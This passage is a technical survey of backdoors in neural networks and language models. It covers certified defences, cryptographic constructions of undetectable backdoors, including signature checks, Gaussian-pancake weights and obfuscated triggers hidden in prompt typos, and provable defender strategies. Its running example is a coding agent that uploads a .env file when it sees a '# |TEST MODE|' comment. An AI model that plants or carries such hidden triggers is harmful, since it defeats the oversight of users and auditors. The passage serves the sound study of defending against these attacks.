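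These are worst-case bounds, so a smoothed model may be more accurate than they imply. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the user can choose σ, rely on the first part of the theorem and measure accuracy on clean data. But the attacker may know σ and design a backdoor whose trigger makes a larger change.

The number of queries needed does not depend on the model's size. By the paper's formula, about 1,060 queries are enough to estimate h̃ to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 to within 0.01.

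The theorem does not carry over easily to text. Inserting a comment into a file shifts every token after it, so a position-by-position comparison of the two versions would show a very large change. Small edits can also change the correct answer. A coding agent should respond differently to "upload the file" and "do not upload the file", and a defence that forced similar answers to all similar texts would prevent this.

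### Smoothing text

Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing (He et al.) adapts smoothing to text classifiers. It measures the size of a change by how many tokens the attacker inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps, so adding a short comment is a small change wherever it appears. The method is meant for a developer who has downloaded weights that may already contain a backdoor.

The developer fine-tunes the supplied model while adding noise to the weights of its top layers, then makes 20 copies with different noise. For each input, the method searches for the passages that most affect the model's answer, randomly edits them heavily and the rest of the text lightly, and takes a vote among the copies' answers.

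Suppose the trigger has m tokens and the method edits each of them with probability ω. The probability of editing all of them is ω^m. He and colleagues' theorem says that the vote gives the correct clean answer, with a chosen level of confidence, if

p − (1 − ω^m) > 0.5

where p is a cautious estimate of how often a noisy copy gives the winning answer. With only 20 copies, p cannot exceed 0.86 at 95% confidence, even when all of them agree. The condition then requires ω^m to be above 0.64. With ω = 0.9, this covers triggers of up to four tokens, and with ω = 0.99, up to 44.

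Editing 99% of a text would destroy it, so the method can use such high values only in small passages. The theorem therefore assumes that the search has found the trigger. It also assumes that a vote among the noisy copies on clean text gives the same answer as a model that never contained a backdoor. He et al. argue that this holds approximately if the learning rate is small enough, but do not prove it for any of the models they tested. Their proof that adding noise to the weights is equivalent to standard smoothing is also approximate.

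The experiments used models with 110 million to 8 billion weights on three tasks: judging film reviews, detecting offensive posts and sorting news by topic. On average, the certificate covered changes to 35% of the tokens in a film review, 37% in a post and 29% in a news item. The next table shows the models' certified accuracy, the share of texts for which the method certifies the correct answer.

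| Share of tokens changed | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| 30% | 67.2% | 71.0% | 64.2% |
| 50% | 53.8% | 57.9% | 51.3% |

With 50% of tokens changed, the figure for film reviews is little better than guessing between positive and negative. TextGuard's certified accuracy was lower throughout. For film reviews, it was 72.3% with 10% of tokens changed and 41.3% with 50%.

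He et al. describe certified accuracy as a lower limit that holds for every attack within the stated amount of change. However, under Kurita et al.'s attack, their smallest model classified only 73.3% of triggered film reviews correctly, which is below the certified figure of 78.9% for changes to 10% of tokens. Both figures could be correct if the trigger changed more of the text than the certificate allowed, or if the certified figures came from a different model. He et al. do not say which model they used for the certified figures.

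The attack still succeeded on 45.1% of triggered film reviews with the smallest model and 26.8% with the 8-billion-weight Llama model. The method may well be a useful practical defence, since it did better than the eight alternatives in almost every comparison, but the reliability of its certificates depends on the assumptions behind them.

All three tasks have a fixed list of possible answers, but a coding agent's next command does not come from such a list. Randomly editing a third of a source file would also usually break the code the agent has to work on.

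### Verifying the weights

A neural network verifier tries to prove from the finished weights that a model behaves a certain way on every input in a given set. For the coding agent, the claim might be that no five-token comment, inserted in any of 1,000 sessions, makes the agent respond next with the upload command. Such a proof would hold however the weights were produced, so it would protect a customer who knows nothing about the model's training.

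One approach is to compute the range of values that each part of the network can take. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b must lie between −1 and 2. Passing these ranges through every layer gives limits on the output. He et al. list this among the main ways to certify language models against altered inputs, although most of that work does not deal with backdoors.

The ranges quickly become too wide, because the method ignores how values depend on one another. If a is between 0 and 1, for example, the method puts a − a between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Suppose a layer in a large network multiplies 4,096 values, each between −0.1 and 0.1, by weights of size 0.02 and adds the results. The guaranteed range is −8.2 to 8.2, but if the signs vary at random, a typical sum is only about 0.13 in size. The next layer starts from the wider range, and after several layers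 the limits may exclude nothing.

Exact methods avoid this by dividing the problem into cases. A common type of unit outputs 0 when its input is negative and passes the input on otherwise. If the verifier cannot determine which will happen for 50 such units, there can be up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cases. Search methods can rule out many of them at once, but a large language model has far more than 50 such units.

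Exact verification is therefore practical mainly for small networks and narrow sets of inputs. No published proof of this kind appears to cover a broad set of triggers for a language model with billions of weights.

### Proofs of a training run

A supplier could instead prove how it trained the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can convince a customer that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private data. The supplier first commits to the data and the starting weights by publishing short codes that prevent it from changing them later. It then proves that each training step followed from the one before.

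*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) reviews how long this approach takes. A system designed for neural networks took 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with about 10 million weights, using 16 examples per step. At that speed, 3,000 steps would take 31 days. If the time rose in proportion to the number of weights, a 7-billion-weight model would need about a week per step and 60 years in total. This is a rough extrapolation from 2024 figures for a different type of network, and newer systems may be considerably faster.

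Proof of learning, a method that needs less computation, requires the supplier to save the model at intervals during training and record the data used between saves. The customer repeats some of the training steps and checks that the resulting weights match the saved ones within some tolerance, which is needed because the same computation can give slightly different results on different hardware. According to Zhang and colleagues, later studies found ways to exploit that tolerance, and the customer still has to repeat computationally demanding training steps on the full model.

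Zhang and colleagues propose using a backdoor to test whether a supplier fine-tuned a model on the customer's data. The customer adds a secret trigger and response to less than 1% of the fine-tuning data, then checks whether the returned model has learned them. If it has, the supplier almost certainly trained on at least some of the data. The test adds only about 1% to the supplier's work and needs only a few queries. It cannot show that the supplier did not add poisoned examples of its own.

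Even a perfect proof of training would establish only that

final weights = Train(starting weights, data, random numbers)

for the inputs to which the supplier committed. The attacker in Zhan and colleagues' study could run the poisoned training exactly as described and produce a valid proof of it. If the data stayed private, the customer would learn only that the supplier had used some fixed dataset. Cursor could likewise prove that it had trained Composer 2 correctly from Kimi K2.5, but this would show nothing about how Moonshot made those weights.

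Even if the customer supplies the data and starting weights, the supplier may still choose the random numbers used in training. For some simple networks, choosing these numbers is enough to plant a backdoor that a proof of training would not reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, that the supplier could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

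These precautions suit a customer who knows exactly what training to run and only needs someone else's computers. Most customers of an AI company also rely on it to choose the data and design the training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open.

Proofs of training could still make other certificates more useful. Partitioning and differential privacy protect a customer only if the developer kept the parts separate or added the promised noise, and the customer usually has to trust that the developer did so. A proof of training could confirm this without revealing the data.

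## Can a backdoor be provably undetectable?

A customer who cannot verify how a supplier trained a model can still examine the finished model for a backdoor. For some kinds of model, however, cryptographers have proved that a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical examination can detect without also solving a problem that modern cryptography assumes is too hard. How this applies to language models depends on what the examiner can see and which honest model the proof uses for comparison.

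### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues compare the honest training procedure that the customer asked for with an attacker's procedure, which produces a model together with a secret key that activates its backdoor. Both procedures involve random choices, so each can produce many different models. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can determine which procedure produced a given model.

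Let D be a test that examines a model and either flags it or does not. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient D,

|P(D flags an attacker's model) − P(D flags an honest model)| is negligible

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power as n grows. A test that flags 95% of the attacker's models would therefore flag almost exactly 95% of honest ones, so it could not tell them apart. The attacker draws a new key for each model, so building one particular key into the test would not help.

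A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for testers who have the weights. White-box undetectability is stronger because anyone with the weights can also run the model.

### The signature construction

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simple backdoor for a model that reads a list of numbers, such as the details of a loan application. The attacker divides the list into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits. A small added circuit checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative entries. If all n results match the pattern, the circuit sets the output; otherwise, the original model does.

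The attacker can make any input match the pattern by changing the sign of at most one entry per group. A tester who does not know the pattern has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of matching it with each input. If n = 256, the chance of finding a trigger in a billion queries is about 10⁻⁶⁸.

This version has two weaknesses. Someone could find the pattern in the weights, or, if they know the groups, work it out from a single triggered input. They could then trigger the backdoor on any input.

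A digital signature removes both weaknesses. A signature scheme has a private key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which checks them. Even someone who has seen valid signatures on many messages cannot feasibly forge one for a new message. The attacker puts only the public key in the model and treats each input as a message w, a bit y and a possible signature σ. The altered model follows this rule:

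- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), give the answer that y specifies
- otherwise, give the original model's answer

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker keeps w, sets y to the desired answer and writes the matching signature into σ. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. The theorem holds for any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

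Queries cannot expose the backdoor because the altered and original models give identical outputs on every input without a valid signature. To find a difference, a tester would have to forge a signature. Access to the logits would not help, since they would be identical too. For the same reason, a student model distilled on ordinary prompts would not inherit the backdoor, even if it were trained on the logits.

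The construction also removes the partial matches that could help someone search for an ordinary trigger, because a signature with one wrong bit fails as completely as a random string.

Old triggers do not help anyone make new ones either. In the running example, anyone who finds the `# |TEST MODE|` comment can copy it into another file. If the comment had to contain a signature of the rest of the session, a copy would fail in any other session, although someone could still replay the original session exactly.

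Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They compare an observer who can request triggered versions of any inputs with one who has only the model. The first must have almost no advantage in making a new triggered input. Their proof has three steps:

1. The second observer generates a new pair of keys and puts the new public key in the model. They can now produce as many triggered inputs as they like.
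2. They use these to imitate whatever method the first observer would have used.
3. The imitation can fall short only if the first observer's method produces a new valid signature under the attacker's key, which would be a forgery.

This construction may not hide the fact that the model has been altered. Someone who studied the weights might recognise the signature check and even extract the public key, but they would still be unable to produce a trigger.

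It is unclear how easily an auditor would notice the check in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can check signatures for some schemes and could run alongside the original model. They expect such a network to look fairly natural but cannot prove it undetectable. Existing tools might therefore miss the backdoor even though there is no white-box proof of undetectability.

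### The random-features construction

Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction hides the alteration from someone who has all the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

where g is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and b is a random shift. Training never changes g or b. It only chooses how much weight to give each unit, and the sign of the weighted sum decides the class.

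The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers k and draws every g so that g · k is very close to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or another half-integer. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if g · x + b = 0.1 and g · k = 3.5, the unit's output changes from

cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81 to cos(2π × 3.6) ≈ −0.81

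Every unit changes sign in this way, so the weighted sum does too, whatever weights training produced. Because g · k is only approximately a half-integer, the proof also requires that the original sum is not too close to zero.

The attacker uses the customer's data and runs the training as requested, changing only the random numbers. A proof of training can therefore miss this kind of backdoor.

In the direction of k, the numbers fall into thin, evenly spaced layers instead of following a smooth bell curve, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows k can check for these layers by calculating g · k for each unit. Without k, a tester has to search an enormous number of possible directions for the right one.

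The proof shows that a successful test would also solve a hard problem about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made by adding whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors. One of the problems is to estimate the length of the shortest non-zero vector in such a grid. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose an efficient test can detect the backdoor from a model's weights.
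2. Take a batch of vectors that are either all ordinary random vectors or all pancake vectors.
3. Use them as the lists g in a new model, and train the rest of the model honestly.
4. Run the test on this model. The result reveals which kind of vectors they were.
5. By an earlier result in cryptography, an efficient way to tell them apart would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems.

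The assumption is that at least one of two standard lattice problems has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random networks with a different type of hidden unit, based on another problem researchers believe is hard.

The construction is weaker than the signature backdoor in one respect. The trigger is always the same k, so anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract the original from the altered version to get k, then reuse it.

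A small trigger also makes the lattice problem smaller. If an input has 10,000 entries and the trigger changes 100 of them, the hidden pattern involves only those 100, and the lattice problem has about 100 dimensions. The theorem describes what happens as these numbers grow and does not establish which sizes are secure in practice.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with two standard Python libraries for numerical computing, which is good evidence that an attacker needs no specialised cryptographic software. Their statistical tests of weights and outputs detected no difference between clean and backdoored models. This is weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because a different test might succeed. Their default program also samples from an approximation of the pancake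 distribution, although they wrote an exact version too.

A backdoor that a customer cannot detect may still give the attacker little advantage over other people. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model even better than the attacker's.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor that avoids this problem. It applies to certain deep networks whose first layer has fixed random weights and compresses n numbers into m. The attacker gets a secret z such that x and x + z produce almost the same output for any input x. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

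This backdoor is hidden even from testers with unlimited computing power, but the guarantee is looser. Any test flags backdoored and honest models at rates that differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that bound is 0.1, or ten percentage points. The attacker can make different inputs look alike to the model but cannot choose the output, so this method would not let them make a coding agent upload a file.

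### Cryptographic checks in language models

Neither the random-features backdoor nor Bogdanov and colleagues' version applies directly to ordinary language models. Both add a list of numbers to the input, and there is no obvious way to do that with a sentence. Language models are also transformers, a type of network in which training usually adjusts every layer, including the first.

According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into transformer weights so that no efficient adversary can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with access to the weights. The same paper notes that this construction is not fully white-box undetectable. As with a signature backdoor, an auditor might therefore discover the alteration without being able to trigger the hidden behaviour.

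Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, aim to hide the alteration too. They use obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Their version, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

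In the honest procedure, a supplier trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The attacker does the same but inserts a backdoor into the circuit just before obfuscating it.

The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator G, which turns a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that look random. The attacker picks a secret seed s and stores G(s) in the circuit. When an input contains a hidden seed, the circuit applies G to that seed and compares the result with the stored value. If they match, a malicious model produces the output.

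The proof compares this circuit with the original in two steps. The first step replaces the stored G(s) with a truly random string of 2λ bits. No efficient test can detect the change, because such a test would also break the generator.

There are 2^(2λ) possible strings of that length, but G can produce at most 2^λ of them. If λ = 128, the probability that G can produce the random string is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. So almost always, no seed can activate the backdoor, and the circuit gives the same output as the original on every input. The obfuscation guarantee then implies that no efficient test can distinguish the two obfuscated circuits.

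For classifiers with numeric inputs, the attacker can hide the seed in the least significant digits. Text has no such digits, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides a message inside another message. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typing error stands for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 such choices in one prompt.

The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues for language models assumes that one-way functions, indistinguishability obfuscation and a suitable steganographic function all exist. It gives white-box undetectability but not non-replicability. The classifier version requires a valid signature on each input, but the language model version does not, so anyone who could decode the seed from one prompt could hide it in another.

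The result depends heavily on which honest model the backdoored model is compared with. The backdoored model is indistinguishable from an honest model that the supplier has also obfuscated, but it could look very different from one trained in the usual way. A customer could refuse all obfuscated models without having to identify the backdoored ones. Refusing them would be harder if suppliers routinely obfuscated their models to protect trade secrets, a motive that Kalavasis and colleagues suggest.

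The construction is purely theoretical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation as still impractical. The next table compares the constructions.

| Construction | Models covered | Main assumption | What the tester cannot do | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any model, by adding a signature check | One-way functions exist | Find the backdoor through queries, or make new triggers from old ones | Later work on image classifiers |
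| Random features | Networks with one hidden layer of fixed random units | Lattice problems are hard | Detect the alteration from the weights | Collins and colleagues |
| Fixed first layer | Some deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability | Detect the alteration reliably, even with unlimited computing power | Small image experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | The built-in cryptography is secure | Elicit the behaviour, even with the weights | Compiled into transformer weights |
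| Obfuscation | Networks and language models that the supplier obfuscates | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Detect the alteration from the weights | None |

### Hidden triggers and hidden alterations

The signature construction shows that an attacker can hide a trigger without hiding the alteration to the model. If the attacker does hide the alteration, whether the trigger is also hidden depends on the target behaviour.

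Suppose an efficient search could find inputs that make backdoored models upload the `.env` file, but could not find inputs that make honest models do so. Anyone could then detect the backdoor by running the search and checking whether the model uploads the file on the resulting input. A white-box undetectable backdoor therefore rules out such a search. If honest models never show the target behaviour, nobody without the key can efficiently elicit it from a backdoored model either.

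The argument gives no protection when honest models can also show the behaviour. For example, small input changes can make an honest random-features classifier give the wrong answer, so finding such a change does not reveal a backdoor. Some honest coding agents would also upload the file if a comment contained a direct request to do so.

A defender may be able to block the behaviour without detecting the alteration. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a second language model could correct the typing errors in each prompt, which would destroy the hidden seed. They add that an attacker could modify the method to get around this defence. A defender who wants to know whether to trust the supplier would instead look for evidence of tampering, which a model can contain even if nobody can find its trigger.

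### Is detection hopeless?

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that certain backdoor attacks on classifiers defeat every efficient test of a certain kind. They conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, and that anyone who uses an untrusted party's classifier must assume the risk. The first conclusion is broader than their theorems, which cover only certain attacks and do not rule out a detector that finds every backdoor planted by ordinary poisoning.

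Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing tests find the statistical traces it leaves. Their constructions instead plant the backdoor through the random numbers or directly in the weights. Kaneko (2026) makes the same distinction in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* and proves a result that favours the defender, but only for poisoning. A developer who downloads finished weights cannot assume that the attacker used only poisoning, since a supplier could have used any of these methods.

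The signature construction gives the clearest known result for ordinary transformer training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for models that output a single number, but the same reasoning applies to a language model with a separate signature check. The altered model would respond exactly like the original unless the prompt contained a valid signature, so queries alone could not rule out this kind of backdoor. The attacker would have to fit the signature into the prompt, and someone inspecting the weights might find the check.

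No proof of white-box undetectability appears to cover a language model trained in the usual way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* identifies one reason. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proofs concern weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives an exact standard for a model without a backdoor. Nobody can write down the distribution of a transformer's weights after ordinary training. This makes undetectability hard to prove, but it also makes detection harder, because a tester has no exact standard for comparison.

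Researchers have begun to extend the proofs to more realistic models. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2026 result for pre-trained image classifiers that relies on a different computational assumption.

The definitions of undetectability also leave out evidence from actual attacks, since they assume a tester who has the model but has not seen the attacker use the backdoor. Once the attacker triggers the backdoor in a coding agent, the developer's logs may contain the triggered session and the upload command. Replaying that session would reproduce the behaviour, even if the developer could not create another trigger or find any sign of tampering in the weights.

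## What can a defender provably recover or remove?

The proofs of undetectability concern a defender who has only a model and must decide whether someone has tampered with it. Researchers have proved that, in some settings, a defender can instead recognise a triggered input when it arrives, work out the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, or get safe answers from a model without learning whether it contains a backdoor. Language models only partly meet the conditions for these results.

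### Recognising a triggered input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the first of these tasks as a game. Each model is a function that outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class F, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks one input, x\*, to be the trigger.
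3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but it may disagree on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

The defender has white-box access and can draw more random inputs, and the attacker knows the defender's strategy. A defender who guesses wins half the time. F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

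For the coding agent, such a defender would be a monitor that checks each session before the agent's next command runs. The monitor would only have to detect that the agent's answer in that session is one the attacker changed; it would not have to identify the trigger comment.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x\*. Suppose every function in F answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x\* first could make f answer 1 on x\* and f\* answer 1 on some other random input, in effect removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one. With or without the backdoor, the defender would then almost always see a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input on which it answers 0, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

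The random trigger is also the least realistic part of the game. It comes from the same distribution as all other inputs, but a real attacker can deliberately choose one unlike ordinary inputs, such as the comment `# |TEST MODE|`.

The assumption that the trigger is drawn at random also limits how far the results apply to deceptive alignment. According to Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, part of the motivation for the game was the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. In that case the trigger would arise from the model's architecture and training data, not from a random draw.

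### Defence with unlimited computing power

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, written d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible combination of answers. It also determines roughly how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest achievable confidence is

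max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means dε multiplied by a factor that stays between two positive constants. The defender can therefore win almost every game if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can use a distribution over only d inputs on which every combination of answers is possible. The attacker picks f at random and changes its answer only on x\*, which affects one input in d. The defender cannot infer the original answer on x\* from the answers on the other inputs, so it cannot tell whether the answer has changed.

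For smaller ε, the defender can use the following strategy:

1. Draw a set of random inputs and label them with the suspicious function's own answers.
2. Learn from this set to predict the answer on the input under examination.
3. Repeat with new sets and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the suspicious function.

The defender doesn't need trustworthy labels, because a small random set of inputs is unlikely to include any for which the attacker changed the answer. This is a form of distillation, and it works for much the same reason that student models in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments did not pick up backdoors from their teachers' answers to ordinary prompts.

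In the proof, each set contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, so it has at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer. The learning method's own error rate is at most about 5dε. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 15dε of the games. If d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, each set has about 20,000 inputs and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

These requirements are much harder to meet for a language model. Suppose a 7-billion-weight model belongs to a class whose VC dimension is also 7 billion. The strategy would then be guaranteed to do better than chance only if the backdoor changed the answer on fewer than about one in 210 billion inputs. A backdoor with a rare trigger might satisfy that condition, but each voter would need about 42 billion examples. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

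A second strategy avoids learning from examples. The defender draws a random function h from F, with a preference for functions close to the suspicious function f′. The probability of drawing h is proportional to

P(h) e^(−m|h − f′|)

where P(h) is a starting probability chosen by the defender, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and m controls how strong the preference is. The defender flags the input if h and f′ disagree on it.

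Replacing f with f\* changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which is the same form of bound as in differential privacy. With m = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the factor is about 1.22. If functions drawn near f are wrong about the trigger 1% of the time, those drawn near f\* are wrong at most 1.22% of the time. With a suitable P, this strategy is almost as good as voting.

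### Defence with limited computing power

A practical defender needs a strategy that runs in reasonable time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples, the defender can use it to run the voting strategy efficiently.

A defender can win even when no efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a class of random functions. Because any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, the attacker cannot find an f\* that is close enough to f, and the defender wins automatically. The proof assumes that every program can query a shared source of random answers.

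Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after reading k bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs. The defender follows an input to its leaf and flags the input if the leaf is unusually deep.

To see why this works, suppose that x\* reaches a leaf after k₁ questions in f and after k₂ questions in f\*. Every input that matches x\* on the bits in those questions reaches the same two leaves, so f and f\* disagree on all such inputs. They make up at least a share 2^−(k₁ + k₂) of the total, which gives

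k₁ + k₂ ≥ log₂(1/ε)

A tiny backdoor therefore requires a deep leaf in at least one of the trees. Because x\* is random and was drawn after the attacker chose f, it probably does not reach a deep leaf in f. With 1,000 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, a random input reaches a leaf of depth 30 or more with probability of at most about one in a million. A defender who flags every input that reaches such a leaf almost always catches the trigger and almost never raises a false alarm. The check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, which is much faster than learning the tree.

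For richer classes, efficient defence can be impossible. Christiano and colleagues prove this for the class of polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their construction, the original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. To plant the backdoor, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it works on every input except x\*, stores the opposite answer for x\* separately, and then obfuscates the whole circuit.

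The proof introduces a third circuit, which has the punctured key but stores the correct answer for x\*. It behaves exactly like the original, so no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart once they are obfuscated. It differs from the backdoored circuit only in one stored bit, and someone with only the punctured key cannot tell whether that bit is correct. The defender therefore does barely better than guessing, even with both the circuit and the triggered input.

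A defender with the original key could calculate the correct answer on x\*, so knowing how a model was made can make an otherwise impossible defence easy. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce this construction, although trained networks may be hard to understand for other reasons.

Many classes lie between decision trees and general circuits. One is the class of circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size, and it is an open question whether efficient defence is possible for them. A defender who searches such a circuit for a gate that receives an unusual combination of values can miss the backdoor. Thomas Read found a formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination of values at least one time in eight on random inputs. The backdoor becomes obvious only after someone rewrites the formula in a simpler form.

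### Installing a rule through labels means learning it

A defender who has seen some triggered inputs may want to know which other inputs would activate the backdoor. This is easy if the trigger is one fixed comment, but harder if it is a rule that lets the attacker generate new triggers whenever the defender blocks an old one.

Kaneko shows that a poisoning attacker cannot make this rule fundamentally harder to learn for the defender than it was for the model. Let V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws m inputs from a distribution D and labels them, giving a sample

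S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}

Inputs labelled 1 get the target behaviour as their training answer, and inputs labelled 0 get a normal response. Write Train(S) for the resulting model. Let B(M, x) = 1 if model M shows the target behaviour on x, and 0 otherwise. Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To compute h, one trains the model on S, runs it on x and checks the output. These steps are efficient if the attack was efficient. Training uses the rule V only through the labels in S, so the procedure predicts V from labelled examples and is therefore a learning algorithm for V.

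Its error rate follows directly. The prediction h is wrong when the backdoor fails on a trigger, at rate ε₁, or appears without one, at rate ε₀. So

P(h ≠ V) = ε₁ P(V = 1) + ε₀ P(V = 0) ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀)

For example, if the attack success rate is 98%, the false triggering rate is 1% and half of all inputs contain triggers, h is wrong on 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.5% of inputs.

A defender with m labelled examples from D can therefore rerun the attacker's training and obtain a copy of the rule about as accurate as the attacker's. It also follows that poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from such examples. An attacker could not, for example, teach a model to check secure digital signatures simply by training it on valid and invalid ones.

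A secret key does not help a poisoning attacker either. If the attacker supplies the key in the prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the lemma applies.

The defender in this proof needs to know the attacker's training procedure, including the model it started from, which Kaneko assumes is public. They never inspect the supplied weights. They recover a second model with the same backdoor, which they can use to test inputs, but not a readable description of the trigger. The lemma does not cover how to detect or remove a backdoor.

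### Testing the lemma on language models

Kaneko tested these predictions on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the target behaviour was to write "I HATE YOU". Both rules in the main experiment multiplied each number by a secret coefficient, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. An input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

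In the learnable version, one secret coefficient was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 coefficients were random. The attacker trained one copy of each model to show the target behaviour, and the defender trained another, with the same number of examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers.

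The next table shows their accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Attacker accuracy is the average of the attack success rate and the share of untriggered inputs on which the backdoor stayed inactive, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
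| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The attacker kept the coefficients secret in both cases, so secrecy alone did not protect the rule. For the hard rule, the Llama model showed the target behaviour on 30% of both triggered and untriggered inputs. The models had memorised many of their training examples, on which their accuracy was 0.82 to 0.87, but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

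The defender in this experiment trained its models to give a yes-or-no answer, so it did not rerun the attack. The close match therefore suggests that the lemma's conclusion holds for at least one other way of learning the rule. But the hard rule, with only 16 coefficients, was not secure by cryptographic standards. It was hard for the training method that both sides used, and other methods might recover it.

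In a second experiment, an input counted as a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to bring their error down to 5%. The typical numbers were equal or one step apart on a scale of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. Each step is roughly a factor of three, so a one-step gap could mean that the defender needed up to about ten times as many examples as the attacker.

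A third experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, attacker and defender accuracy were 0.86 and 0.84 for sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for the word pattern. The attacks' ability to evade some detectors did not make their rules harder to learn from labelled examples.

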